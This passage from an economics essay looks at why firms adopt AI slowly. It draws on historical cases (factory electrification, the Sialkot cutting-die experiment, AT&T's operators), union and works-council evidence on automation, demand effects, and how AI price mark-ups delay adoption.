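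The large gains came from giving every machine its own electric motor. Factories no longer needed drive shafts, so they could be light, single-story buildings with machines arranged in the order of the work. Materials moved through faster, and one department could make changes without stopping the whole plant. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, considers the energy savings less important than the extra output from the same labor and capital. But these gains required a new factory, and replacing the old one did not pay as long as it still worked.

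Manufacturers built many new plants in the 1920s. Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, after three decades of growth below 1% a year, and growth accelerated in 13 of 14 industry groups. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% to nearly 80%, which corresponds to an adoption rate λ of about 0.09.

Reorganization was only one cause of the delay. Electric power became much cheaper only after about 1914. Hourly wages in industry, relative to prices, were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, because war and then new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe. So p fell and w rose just as owners were ready to replace their old buildings, and David and Wright do not separate the three effects. Using the full delay to measure c would therefore overstate c.

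*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains how reorganizing also distorts productivity statistics. If a firm of 100 people assigns ten of them to spend a year designing new procedures around AI, it sells less with the same wage bill, so its measured productivity falls. The ten have produced something valuable, but the accounts do not list procedures and skills as assets. Later, the procedures bring in sales that no recorded investment explains, and measured productivity grows faster than true productivity. Plotted over time, the error falls and then rises in the shape of a J.

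Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson infer the size of this hidden investment from share prices. If a firm spends $1 million on computers and investors then value it at $3 million more, Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the procedures and training that went with the computers. On this basis, they estimate that US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level. They found that AI's contribution was still small but growing. However, a share price also rises when investors expect a firm to dominate its market, so some of the 15.9% could reflect market power.

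The productivity J-curve is a weak explanation for today's flat productivity among AI users, because the curve begins only once firms invest in reorganizing, and most have not. *Businesses are investing in AI faster than they can make it pay*, The Productivity Institute's summary of research that a technology company commissioned in 2026, reports that only one organization in four has changed how it works to make the most of AI. The other three quarters have made little of the unmeasured investment that causes the curve's initial dip.

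### The soccer-ball experiment

Most soccer-ball makers offered a better cutting tool in Sialkot, Pakistan, made little or no use of it, and cost cannot explain why. The city's 135 firms cut hexagons and pentagons from sheets of artificial leather with a metal die. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (*Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, 2014) invented a die that fits more pentagons onto each sheet. It lowers total costs by about 1%, in an industry where profit margins average 8%, and requires little change to the rest of production. In May 2012 they gave it to 35 firms chosen at random. Fifteen months later, only five of these had used it to make more than 1,000 balls.

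When Atkin and colleagues asked the other firms why they had not adopted the die, the most common answer was that the cutters were unwilling to use it. More than 90% of firms paid cutters purely by the piece. The new die slowed cutters down while they were learning, so they would earn less, and the owner would keep the savings on leather. Some cutters told the owners that the die did not work well, and the owners, who rarely cut leather themselves, could not easily check. One of the largest firms, which paid its cutters a fixed salary with a bonus, bought 32 dies although it had not received a free one.

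Atkin and colleagues then tested this explanation with a second experiment on 31 of the firms. In one group, they reminded owners of the die's benefits and offered another demonstration. In the other, they also explained the conflict over pay and offered one cutter $150 and one printer $120, about a month's wages each, if they could show the owner within a month that they had mastered the new method. Each group had 13 firms that were not yet using the die. Of these, five in the bonus group adopted it and none in the other group did.

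The sample is small, though statistical tests designed for small samples support the result. The experiment also combined an explanation to the owner with a payment, so it cannot show which mattered more. The obstacle was still cheap to remove. At the median firm the die saved an estimated $493 a month, so a bonus of $270 would have paid for itself within weeks. Owners could have offered the bonus themselves, but either they did not think of it or they expected the trouble of changing the pay system to outweigh the benefit.

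A manager who asks staff to report on an AI tool that might replace them is in much the same position as those owners. IFOW, a British research institute on the future of work, found low uptake and poor returns in organizations that excluded employees from decisions about AI. These were case studies, and badly run firms might both exclude their staff and choose poor tools, but the pattern is what one would expect from the Sialkot experiment.

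### Why AT&T took ninety years to replace its operators

Almon Strowger invented an automatic telephone switch in 1889, but AT&T, which dominated the American telephone industry, did not open its first dial service until 1919 and replaced its last manual exchange in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, chose this case because the usual explanations for slow adoption do not apply, since AT&T had money, skilled managers and its own equipment factory. It also had a strong motive to automate, because the number of possible connections grows with roughly the square of the number of subscribers, and by the 1920s AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, with operators making up over half its workforce.

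Telephone operators were hard to replace with machines because they did much more than connect calls. They also timed calls, wrote the tickets AT&T used to bill customers, looked up numbers and handled emergencies. Customers asked for a line by an exchange name and four digits, and they couldn't dial the name until AT&T added letters to the dial. Automation also required new handsets, directories, buildings and accounting methods, and customers had to learn to dial. Regulators had to approve any change in prices.

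Feigenbaum and Gross built a model of this problem. Suppose, as a simplified example, that switching and billing a call together cost $1.00 before any savings. Automating either task saves 15 cents, and doing both tasks by the same method, whether manual or automatic, saves 20 cents.

| What the company automates | Cost per call |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.80 |
| Switching only | $0.85 |
| Switching and billing | $0.50 |

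The company rejects an automatic switch that would pay for itself in isolation, because the mismatch with the rest of the system costs more than the switch saves. It therefore has to automate everything or nothing, and automating everything requires a larger investment.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines take over tasks one by one. If tasks depend on each other, as they did at AT&T, firms will wait longer and then automate many at once. Census records from 1910 to 1940 are consistent with this. When a city switched to dialing, its telephone companies cut the number of operators by almost half but hired more clerks and mechanics.

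These links between tasks explain only part of the ninety years, perhaps some of the first thirty and much less of the next sixty. AT&T's early tests of automatic switches failed for technical reasons, and the machines did not match operators for speed and accuracy until the late 1910s. The slow spread after 1919 had more to do with market size, because automation saved far less in small towns. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities that Feigenbaum and Gross studied had at least some dial service, compared with 7% of those outside the top 500.

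### What sociologists saw in hospitals, police stations and courts

Economists usually study an organization through its accounts or surveys, but some sociologists have spent months inside one, watching people use a new technology. For *Technology as an Occasion for Structuring* (1986), Stephen Barley observed the radiology departments of two Massachusetts hospitals that had recently begun using identical CT scanners, which make cross-sectional X-ray images. In one department, experienced technologists soon made most of the routine decisions. Radiologists who knew less about the scanner found it awkward to ask them for help and began to stay away. In the other department, the technologists were beginners, and the radiologists kept giving them orders for much longer.

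The same scanner therefore led to two different ways of working. A growth modeler could not have predicted either from the scanner's price and installation cost, because the outcome depended on who happened to know more when the scanner arrived and on how doctors felt about taking advice from technologists.

Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin compared a large urban police department with a criminal court in *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (2021). Both organizations had adopted software that predicts crime or the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Police officers and legal professionals feared that it would devalue their skills and let managers watch them more closely. Some put off using it, and some obscured the data it relied on. In an earlier study, *Algorithms in Practice* (2017), Christin found similar behavior in courts and newsrooms, where software tracked how many people read each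 article. Staff ignored the numbers, gamed them or openly criticized them, whatever their managers said about the importance of data.

All these organizations had already paid for the software and its installation, so in a model that included only c, they would be getting the benefit. A few workplaces cannot show how common this behavior is, but where it occurs, the number of adopters overstates D, the technology in use.

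### From a higher cost to a lower adoption rate

Firms differ in c, and those with a higher c switch to AI later. Suppose that human work costs $10 a unit and AI work costs $5. Every firm with a c below $5 switches. When the price of AI work falls to $1, firms with a c of up to $9 switch too. Halving that price to 50 cents adds only the firms with a c between $9 and $9.50. Once AI is much cheaper than people, further price cuts do little for adoption, and λ depends mainly on how fast c falls.

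Past cases give some idea of λ for deep changes to production. The share of AT&T's telephones with dial service rose from 32% in 1930 to 60% in 1940, which corresponds to a λ of 0.05, while factory electrification in the 1920s gives 0.09. Both figures are for periods when adoption was well under way, and they include the effects of prices and market size. Even so, they are at the low end of the 0.05 to 0.2 range that surveys suggest for the first use of AI, which is a much smaller step than a deep change to production.

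Better management seems to lower c, though the effect is modest. Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *More than just plug and play*, used official surveys of British firms to test whether management quality in 2020, scored from questions on topics such as targets and promotion, predicted AI use in 2023. After controlling for size, industry, age, region and productivity, firms that scored one standard deviation higher were about 4 percentage points more likely to use AI. About a third of the 1,292 firms used it, and all these factors together explained less than 3% of the variation in use.

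The practices that mattered most were setting targets and tracking performance. Among firms with several sites, those that let individual sites decide on new products were also more likely to use AI. Coyle and colleagues suggest that people close to the work are better at spotting uses for AI, and that measuring performance helps a firm tell which uses are worth keeping. They also suggest that firms that already monitor their staff closely may want to use AI to monitor them more.

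Management scores did not predict the use of robots, specialized software or specialized equipment, and their link with cloud computing was less than half as strong as their link with AI. This may be because adopting AI takes better management than adopting other technologies, or because AI was the newest of the five and good management matters most when a technology is new. The analysis leaves out the half of firms that said AI did not apply to their business. Some of them may have failed to see a use for it, and if those were the worst managed, the true effect of management is larger than the estimate.

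### Whether new firms or AI agents can get around the problem

A start-up has no old shafting to remove and no cutters paid by the piece. If firms built around AI can do the same work for much less, customers may move to them, and the slow pace of change at older firms would then matter less.

The adoption equation shows how many new firms this would take. Suppose new firms take over a share x of the economy's workers and capital each year and use them with the best available technology. D then rises by an extra x × (F − D) each year, so the effective adoption rate is λ + x. With the American λ of 0.05 and available technology F growing by 30% a year, D settles at 14% of F. New firms that took over 5% of the economy each year would raise that level to 25%. They would have to take over 15% a year to raise it to 40%, the level that corresponds to the Danish λ of 0.2.

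New firms matter even more in the S-curve version of the equation, where D cannot grow faster than λ without them. Because new firms start at the frontier, they remove this limit. With λ at 0.2, F growing by 30% and x at 5%, D settles at 25% of F and grows as fast as F, instead of falling ever further behind. Even a moderate flow of new firms can therefore turn a permanent obstacle to explosive growth into a delay, provided that they really do start at the frontier and nobody keeps them out.

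For firms built around AI, x is unknown, but the soccer-ball trade gives one example of its size. Atkin and colleagues report that Pakistan's share of American soccer-ball imports fell from a peak of 71% in 1996 to 17% in 2012, while China's rose from 19% to 71%. Chinese firms made balls by machine, while firms in Sialkot, Pakistan, mostly stitched them by hand. Pakistan lost about 9% of its remaining share each year. That rate is fast enough to matter in the equation, but the decline still took 16 years. The case is extreme because balls are easy to ship and anyone may sell them.

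In the telephone industry, small new independent companies installed Strowger's switches well before AT&T did, especially in rural areas where it was hard to staff a switchboard around the clock. They did not displace AT&T, which bought many of its rivals and refused to connect others to its network. By 1932 AT&T served nearly 80% of American telephones.

Incumbents whose main cost is labor may be easier to displace than factory owners were. An old steam-powered factory could survive because its owner had already paid for it, while a new rival still had to build one. An accounting firm has to pay salaries every month, so a rival that does the same work for a fifth of the cost could undercut it immediately. But the rival would need a license for some work, and clients willing to trust it with their records.

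AI agents might also fit into existing jobs without any reorganization. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that many important technologies required little reorganization. Farmers could plant hybrid corn much as they had planted older kinds, and antibiotics spread quickly without changing how doctors practiced. An agent that reads the same emails and fills in the same forms as a clerk would leave the rest of the office as it was. In the telephone example, a machine that worked smoothly with manual billing would keep the 20-cent saving from matching methods. Automating only the switching would then cost 65 cents instead of 85, and the company could start at once.

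Software development is the best place to look for slow organizational change, because AI has clearly changed how programmers work. The Productivity Institute reports that developers with AI tools write more than three times as much code but release only 30% more software, since people still have to check, test and launch it. This gap is partly an ordinary weak link, which will disappear if AI learns to do the checking. It would be harder to remove if firms insisted on human approval even after AI could check the code reliably. Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, reports similar caution at banks, which are already delaying major changes because they fear hacks and could be liable for an agent's mistakes.

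AI could also do some of the reorganizing. Much of AT&T's work, such as devising the numbering system and new billing procedures, was design work that a capable AI system might finish in days. Winning over regulators, customers, and employees who expect to lose out would probably still take time. According to Peck, Anthropic, which sells AI agents, lists "the natural resistance to change within organizations" as an obstacle to its growth in its filing to go public. Such filings list almost every conceivable risk, so this is weak evidence that the problem is large, but it suggests that the company does not count on its own products to solve it.

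A recruiter told Peck that some companies are replacing 20 to 30% of their senior executives for failing to manage the change to AI. The recruiter's firm earns money from such replacements, so this account may overstate how common they are. New executives would still depend on their staff to tell them which tools work, as the factory owners in Sialkot did.

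## How labor's bargaining power speeds up or slows down automation

In Sialkot, the leather cutters delayed the adoption of a useful tool by telling factory owners that it did not work well. Workers with more bargaining power can object openly. Bargaining power is workers' ability to obtain pay above their next best offer, or a say over how their employer uses technology. It can come from a union, the law, or being hard to replace.

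Higher pay encourages automation because it raises w, the cost of human work. A veto over new technology, a severance rule or a clause that fixes staffing levels discourages automation because it raises c, the cost of reorganizing and getting permission. Suppose AI sellers compete, so a firm pays the competitive price p, and a union first wins a raise and then a staffing clause.

| | p | c | w | Cheaper option |
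|---|---|---|---|---|
| No union | $60 | $30 | $80 | Human ($80 against $90) |
| Union wins higher pay | $60 | $30 | $95 | AI ($90 against $95) |
| Union also wins a staffing clause | $60 | $50 | $95 | Human ($95 against $110) |

A falling AI price soon offsets differences of this size. If p falls by 30% a year, AI becomes the cheaper option after about six months in the first row and ten months in the third. But if the clause added $70 instead of $20, c alone would exceed w, and people would keep the task even if AI were free. A growth modeler needs to know whether cheaper AI can eventually offset the cost a protection adds, or the protection works as a ban. A rule requiring an employer to keep paying a worker to sit beside the machine is effectively a ban, because c then includes all of w.

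Severance rules raise c only for firms that dismiss people. A firm that loses 10% of its staff each year to retirement and other jobs can shrink by a third in four years by not replacing them. The Danish firms that adopted AI did something similar when they cut hiring and kept their staff. Rules that protect current employees can therefore slow automation to the pace at which people leave, and they shift much of the burden to people looking for a first job.

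### When automation targets well-paid jobs

In the second row of the table, the firm saves $5 by switching to AI. Suppose the worker's next best job pays $80, the value of what the worker would produce there. The worker then loses $15, so the firm and the worker together are $10 worse off, because the economy has spent $90 on AI and reorganization to free labor worth $80.

Economists call the worker's $15 a rent, meaning pay above what the worker could get elsewhere, not counting extra pay for rare skills or unpleasant conditions. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) adds rents to a task model much like Jones and Tonetti's. For each task, firms pay a base wage multiplied by a premium, which might come from a union contract, a licensing rule or an employer's wish to motivate staff. Firms compare this full wage with the cost of a machine, so among tasks that machines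 do equally well, they have most reason to automate those with the highest premiums. The displaced workers move to jobs that pay less. Their output there is also worth less, because firms hire until another worker's output is worth just the wage.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that between 1980 and 2016, automation displaced American workers from jobs that paid about 35% more than their next best option. Firms' cost savings raised total factor productivity by 3% over the period, but the loss of these rents offset 60 to 90% of this, leaving a gain of 0.3 to 1.3%. They attribute 52% of the rise in wage inequality between groups of workers to automation, and about a fifth of that to lost rents.

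Nobody can observe rents directly, so Acemoglu and Restrepo looked for signs of them. If automation removes the jobs with high premiums, wages within an exposed group should fall most for workers just below the top, because the worst-paid have no premium to lose and some of the best-paid do jobs that machines cannot do. In the data, the largest losses were between the 70th and 95th percentiles. Exposed groups also moved out of industries and occupations that pay unusually well for workers' qualifications, and out of jobs that people rarely quit.

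The result depends on premiums being rigid. If the worker in the example accepted a cut from $95 to $89, the firm would have no reason to switch, and the economy would waste nothing. Acemoglu and Restrepo treat premiums as fixed, but their argument only requires that premiums don't adjust fully. The movement of American workers out of high-premium jobs is evidence that they don't.

The 60 to 90% offset should not be subtracted from a forecast of AI's benefits, because it is largest when a machine is barely cheaper than a worker. If AI and reorganization together cost $10 instead of $90, the firm would save $85, and the worker's $15 loss would offset only 18% of that. The estimate also covers only what firms save by switching. Jones and Tonetti find much larger gains from automation because they include how machines improve after the switch, and in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model those improvements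 do not directly destroy any rents. However, the worker could lose more than $15 if AI takes over the $80 job as well.

### Hold-up

Bargaining power can also stop firms from investing, a problem economists call hold-up. Suppose a firm spends $100,000 on equipment that will bring in $150,000 if a worker runs it, and that the firm and the worker split whatever is at stake evenly. If the firm could resell the equipment at full price, only the $50,000 surplus is at stake, and each side gets $25,000. But if nobody else would buy the equipment, the firm can't recover its $100,000 once wage talks begin, and a strike would cost it the whole $150,000. The worker can then hold out for $75,000, leaving the firm with less than it paid. A firm that expects this will not buy the equipment.

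In the model in *Institutions, Holdup and Automation* (Presidente 2022), strong labor leads firms to buy more robots and less of the equipment that people operate, because robots do not need workers to operate them and cannot strike. The effect is larger in industries such as car making, where equipment is so specialized that firms can seldom resell it.

With AI, c is the cost most open to hold-up. A firm can cancel an AI subscription, but it cannot resell new procedures or staff retraining, and both are worth little if staff refuse to cooperate. If Presidente's reasoning applies to AI, strong bargaining power would discourage uses that assist workers, by far the most common today, and encourage uses that replace them.

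### Do unions and works councils reduce the use of new technology?

Most of the evidence on bargaining power concerns robots and older digital tools, and little of it suggests that organized workers keep technology out. Presidente tested the hold-up model using data from 1993 to 2015 on 18 industries in 35 countries, and measured sunk costs by how rarely American firms in each industry bought second-hand equipment. In industries with high sunk costs, stronger labor institutions were associated with roughly 0.2 to 0.4 more new robots a year per thousand workers, but less capital investment overall.

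The link between robots and union coverage was statistically weak, and there was no link with union membership. Presidente also warns that industry-level data cannot establish cause. Bargaining power is only one influence on automation. Japan and France each have about 100 robots for every thousand workers in their car industries, although unions cover well under 20% of workers in Japan and nearly all in France.

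Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023), in *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*, instead compared individual workplaces, using a 2019 survey of more than 20,000 across Europe. Workplaces where employees had a union or other elected representatives were more likely to use robots and digital tools such as big-data analytics. This link disappeared when Belloc and colleagues controlled for how much the representatives influenced training, working hours and the organization of work. This suggests that representatives help firms fit new technology into the workplace, which would lower c. Hold-up does not seem to be the reason, because a history of strikes did not account for the link.

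Firms that welcome representatives may be quicker to modernize for other reasons. To better isolate the effect of representation, Belloc and colleagues used an Italian law that gives workers the right to elect representatives in firms with more than 15 employees. Firms just above and below that threshold should otherwise be similar. Representation raised purchases of advanced digital tools by 6 percentage points, with no clear effect on robots or employment. However, the results vary with the statistical method, and findings from firms of about 15 people may not apply to large employers.

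Burdin finds that workplaces with employee representatives also use more digital technology to monitor staff. Representatives may make monitoring more acceptable, or employers may turn to it because other forms of discipline have become harder to use.

German studies disagree about whether works councils reduce the use of digital technology. Workers in any German establishment with at least five permanent employees may elect a works council, an in-house body separate from the unions. Genz, Bellmann and Matthes (2019), in *Do German works councils counter or foster the implementation of digital technologies?*, found less digital technology in establishments with a works council, except where many employees did physically demanding work. In those establishments, having a works council was associated with more digital technology. Stettes, in *Areas of conflict and the role of works councils*,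 found no significant difference in the number of digital technologies between those with and without a works council in a 2022 survey.

Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, followed individual workers in German plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. Works councils did not hinder adoption. Plants with a council bought better robots, though not more of them, and their productivity grew faster afterwards. Before the robots arrived, the share of workers in training was about 5 percentage points higher in plants with a council than in those without; when the robots arrived, the gap was about 15 points. Production workers in plants with a council were also about 4 points more likely to stay. Older workers and those doing routine manual tasks ended up with wages about 3.5% higher than they would have been without a council, mainly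 because councils prevented pay cuts.

Findeisen and colleagues suggest that a works council deters plants from adopting barely profitable robots, so those that still adopt robots choose ones with larger benefits. Likewise, the staffing clause in the table adds $20 to c, which prevents a switch that would have left the firm and the worker a combined $10 worse off. A moderate c can therefore raise productivity, but a c large enough to block a machine much cheaper than the worker lowers it.

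Workers decide whether to elect a works council, so plants with one may differ from others in ways the data do not capture, and those differences may contribute to this benefit. The technologies in all these studies also left most employees with work to do. Representatives who accept a robot that lifts heavy loads may not accept an AI system that makes their members unnecessary.

Early evidence on AI itself shows that works councils are compatible with rapid first use. A Weizenbaum Institute survey, reported in heise online's *AI Turbo in Operation*, found that the share of German companies using AI in regular operations rose from 50% to 62% in a year. That corresponds to an adoption rate λ of about 0.27, higher than the Danish and American figures. The comparison is biased in Germany's favor, because the sample excludes companies with 50 or fewer employees and concentrates on industries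 where AI is most relevant. Where managers involved the works council from the start, as they did in about 53% of cases, employees were much less likely to report that AI had made their work more stressful. The institute's Martin Krzywdzinski concedes that consultation can slow a system's introduction.

### What unions have won in contracts

Labor contracts show which terms enter c. In October 2024, 45,000 dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts struck for three days. They returned after provisionally agreeing to a 62% raise over six years (Fortune, 2025), but the two sides did not settle automation until January. The union's *Master Contract* with the employers' association, the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), raises top hourly pay in steps from $39 to $63 by October 2029. That is a sharp increase in w, and several of the contract's other clauses raise c.

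Until the contract expires in September 2030, ports may not build fully automated terminals or use fully automated container-handling equipment, which the contract defines as "devoid of human interaction". They may remotely operate new cranes in the container yard, but not ship-to-shore cranes. The yard cranes need at least one operator each whenever they are serving ships and trucks at the same time. This staffing rule removes much of the saving in operators' wages, so a remotely operated crane has to pay for itself in other ways, such as by stacking containers more densely.

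The contract delays other technology that affects jobs. An employer must first negotiate staffing with the local union for up to 120 days. A joint committee then has 30 days to resolve any disagreement. If it fails, the question goes to arbitration within another 30 days. The arbitrator must issue a binding ruling within 30 days of the end of the arbitration. A determined employer can therefore get a decision in about seven months plus the length of the arbitration. An employer that breaks the rules pays $10,000 a day.

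A port that is always seven months behind the frontier is about 1% below it if available technology grows by 2% a year, and about 14% below it if available technology grows by 30% a year.

The technology for fully automated ports already exists. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reports that autonomous trucks and cranes entirely replace human operators at the Long Beach Container Terminal in California. Because of pay raises, East Coast employers will save over 60% more by 2030 than in 2024 for each hour of a dockworker's labor that a machine replaces. If the next contract drops the restrictions on automation, ports could automate much faster than they would have without the union.

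Hollywood's unions have won smaller raises and looser restrictions. After a months-long strike, 99% of voting writers approved a contract in October 2023 that included guidelines on AI (Michigan Public, 2023). *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes the contract as protecting authorship and work reserved for writers while letting them use AI voluntarily. The contract left open whether studios may train AI on writers' scripts.

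The writers' 2026 contract, which runs until May 2030, keeps these protections and makes limited progress on AI training. According to a summary by the Writers Guild of America (WGA), a studio must notify the guild if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system, and the guild can ask to discuss payment. The studio does not have to agree to pay. Most minimum rates rise by about 11% over the four years. The guild's announcement, WGA (2026), mentions "industry contraction". That contraction may help explain why writers won less than the dockworkers, since a strike is less of a threat to a studio that is already making fewer shows.

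Actors, who also went on strike in 2023, approved a four-year agreement in 2026 with 91.4% of the vote, Screen Daily reports. It raises minimum pay by 3% a year and strengthens earlier rules on consent and compensation. It also covers "synthetic performers", which TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* defines as those that generative AI creates from scratch rather than by copying a particular person. In the wording quoted by Screen Global Production's *SAG-AFTRA reveals details of new four-year deal with producers* (2026), producers "do not intend" to use one in a human role unless it adds "significant additional value" to the film. An actor could argue that saving a fee adds no value to the film itself, but a statement of intent is harder to enforce than the dockworkers' ban, and the parties could disagree for years about what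 counts as significant.

German law gives works councils a standing role through which they can influence AI without a strike. Employers need only consult the council about new technology as such, but they need its agreement on workplace monitoring, working hours and performance pay. Many AI tools record what employees do, so introducing them can require the council's agreement. Brenscheidt (2026), in *Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany*, warns employers that the council's right to co-decide, known as co-determination, amounts to a veto. The law firm Covington advises companies to assess early whether they must involve the council. Its *German co-determination framework for employers (As of July 2026)* (2026) mentions recruitment, workforce planning and performance management among the uses of AI that employers are now introducing. A council can use its veto to obtain training or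 limits on monitoring, so the right may lead to a negotiated compromise more often than to a ban.

### How much of the economy these agreements reach

Collective agreements cover more than half of workers in most European countries and almost all in Spain, France and Italy, according to Presidente's data, compared with well under 20% in the United States. Works councils represent about 40% of German workers. In 2015 they covered 89% of workers in plants with more than 500 employees, but only 9% in plants with 5 to 50.

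Most of these agreements do not yet contain rules on AI. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* cites a 2025 survey of European services unions by Eurofound, an EU agency, in which 20% reported a company or sector agreement that addressed AI and another 42% were in talks about it. If one in five American agreements had such a clause, fewer than 4% of American workers would be covered. Some of the clauses would be weak, and unions may find it easier to reach more workers through legislation. The dockworkers' contract is detailed but covers only 24,000 container workers at 14 ports, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*.

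In a model with weak links, a few percent of workers could still hold back the whole economy if nobody could do without their tasks. But a union contract binds only particular employers, so other firms can still automate the same tasks. A producer that didn't sign the agreement can make a film with synthetic actors, and an accounting firm without a works council can take clients from a firm that has one. Ports are harder to avoid, because a rival needs a deep harbor and rail connections. Contract clauses are therefore most likely to slow growth in industries that new firms cannot easily enter, and in countries where agreements cover whole sectors.

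In the United States, AI clauses probably have a small direct effect on the economy-wide λ. Pay premiums have the opposite effect and affect more people, because they also arise without unions. Both effects could be larger in much of Europe. A modeler could represent both by giving each industry its own premium on w and its own addition to c, with an expiry date for clauses such as the dockworkers'.

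### Whether falling wages would leave too few buyers

Most households live on their wages, so widespread automation could also reduce the spending that firms depend on. Chen (2026) models this possibility in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*. A firm that replaces workers with AI lowers its own costs, but its former employees then buy less from other firms. No single firm has a reason to take that into account. In Chen's model, falling sales reduce other firms' profits, and those firms respond by replacing more of their own workers.

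The argument depends on workers spending a larger share of their income than owners do. Suppose the economy can produce $100 worth of goods and services, workers receive $60 and spend 80% of it, and owners receive $40 and spend 20%. Households then buy $56 worth. If AI shifts $20 of income from workers to owners, households buy only $44 worth. Unless somebody else buys the other $12 worth, firms will cut production, although they could make as much as before.

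How far spending falls also depends on which workers lose income. Chen notes that the top fifth of American earners account for 47 to 65% of consumer spending and hold many of the office jobs most exposed to AI. Losing well-paid jobs would therefore reduce spending more than losing the same number of lower-paid jobs.

New kinds of work could make up for the lost income, as they roughly did in the past. Chen concludes that labor's share settles at a lower level if AI improves slowly enough, but collapses if AI improves faster than a threshold. The proof in the paper's main text does not establish that threshold, because in its equation for small changes in labor's share, a stronger displacement effect makes the share more stable, while the conclusion requires the opposite. Chen presents the model as a stress test, not a forecast. There is little sign of the first step so far, since nine in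 ten executives in the four-country survey reported no effect of AI on employment.

The standard reply is that investment can replace the missing consumption. Firms can borrow the income that owners save and use it to build data centers, factories and power plants. If investment rises by $12 in the example, total spending stays at $100. Most AI growth models assume that something like this always happens. In GATE, the planner puts whatever households do not consume into chips, research and other capital, so goods never go unsold. Erdil and Besiroglu's simplest model needs a high savings rate for explosive growth, so a shift of income from workers to owners who save more would bring explosive growth closer.

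But investment does not rise automatically when consumption falls. A company builds a data center because it expects to sell the output, and it may hesitate if its customers are losing their jobs. A central bank can encourage borrowing by lowering interest rates, but it can't lower them much further once they are near zero. In the example, a government could tax owners $20 and give the money to workers, which would restore household spending to $56, whatever happened to wages. It could also buy the missing $12 of output itself, for instance by building power lines.

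A shortage of demand is therefore most plausible in the first years of a rapid transition, before investors and governments have adjusted. It would lower output without reducing what the technology could do. Its effect on adoption is harder to predict, because a slump gives firms more reason to cut labor costs but less money to spend on reorganizing. Bargaining power could also raise or lower demand. A staffing clause supports demand by keeping workers employed, since they spend most of their wages. A raise without such a clause supports it only until the employer finds a cheaper machine to replace them.

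## How corporate concentration affects the price and spread of AI

The examples so far have assumed that AI sellers compete, so firms pay the competitive price p. But only a handful of companies make the best AI models, and the market for the chips that run them is even more concentrated. Use of AI can also be concentrated, if one or two firms dominate an industry and learn to use AI before anyone else. And a small group of people may end up owning most of the gains. Each kind of concentration can occur without the others. For example, even if AI sellers keep undercutting each other, a few large retailers could use cheap AI to drive out smaller competitors.

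### Mark-ups

If μ is the factor by which a seller with few rivals raises the price above p, a firm automates when

μp + c < w

Suppose a unit of work costs $60 to do with AI and $80 to do with human labor, and that switching to AI adds $10 for reorganizing and getting permission. If AI is sold at the competitive price of $60, the firm pays $70 in total, so it automates. If sellers charge 1.5 times cost (a markup μ of 1.5), the AI costs the firm $90 and the total is $100, so people keep the task. *GATE* has no μ because its planner gets AI at cost.

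If p then falls 13-fold, to $4.62, the marked-up price is $6.92. The firm now spends more on reorganizing than on the AI, and it would automate unless c were above $73.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate how much AI prices fall each year. Their figures come from Epoch AI, which looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Within 18 months, a newer OpenAI model could match that score for 0.04 cents a question.

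*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower fall in more than 21,000 posted prices. It estimates that prices roughly halve each year after adjusting for quality. Statistical agencies compare each software product only with itself, and their method shows a fall of about 10% a year, because an existing model's price changes much less than the price of a given level of quality. The price buyers pay per completed task has stopped falling because newer models generate more text while reasoning, which has offset the savings.

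When p falls at a steady rate, a fixed mark-up factor μ delays automation by the time p takes to fall by a factor of μ, whatever c and w are.

| Mark-up μ | Delay if p falls 13-fold a year | Delay if p halves each year | Delay if p falls by 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 months | 7 months | 4 years |
| 3 | 5 months | 1.6 years | 10 years |
| 10 | 11 months | 3.3 years | 22 years |

For a firm that wants invoices processed to a fixed standard, the 13-fold figure is roughly the right measure, since the firm can keep switching to the cheapest model that is good enough. But benchmarks use exam questions rather than tasks like processing invoices, and Roodman and Bye themselves call them an imperfect guide to market costs. A firm also pays for failed attempts and for someone to check the results. Zhu's rate is uncertain too, since leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked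 into the models' training data changes it by two thirds.

Some of the fall may also be temporary. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that leading developers' prices in 2024 barely covered the cost of running their models, and may not have covered it. If sellers still accept losses to win customers, μ is below 1 today and will rise when they stop.

### What a monopolist would charge

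A seller without serious rivals would raise μ above 1.5 as its costs fell sharply. In the example, the firm will pay up to $70 for AI that costs about $5 to provide, so a monopolist could raise μ to almost 14 and still make the sale.

Firms differ in c, which limits how much a monopolist can charge. Suppose human work costs every firm $80 and c is spread evenly between $0 and $80. At a price of $5, every firm with a c below $75 switches to AI, which is 94% of them. A monopolist that must charge every firm the same price earns most at $42.50, at which only 47% switch. Even if AI cost nothing to run, the monopolist would set a price at which half the firms would not switch.

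Cheaper technology therefore shortens the delay in adoption caused by a fixed mark-up, but it does not remove the harm a monopoly does to adoption. That harm would be smaller if the monopolist could charge each firm the most it would pay. In that case 94% of firms would switch, but the monopolist would keep all the savings. For a growth model, the size of today's mark-up therefore matters less than whether buyers will be able to choose another seller.

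### Why AI tends toward few sellers

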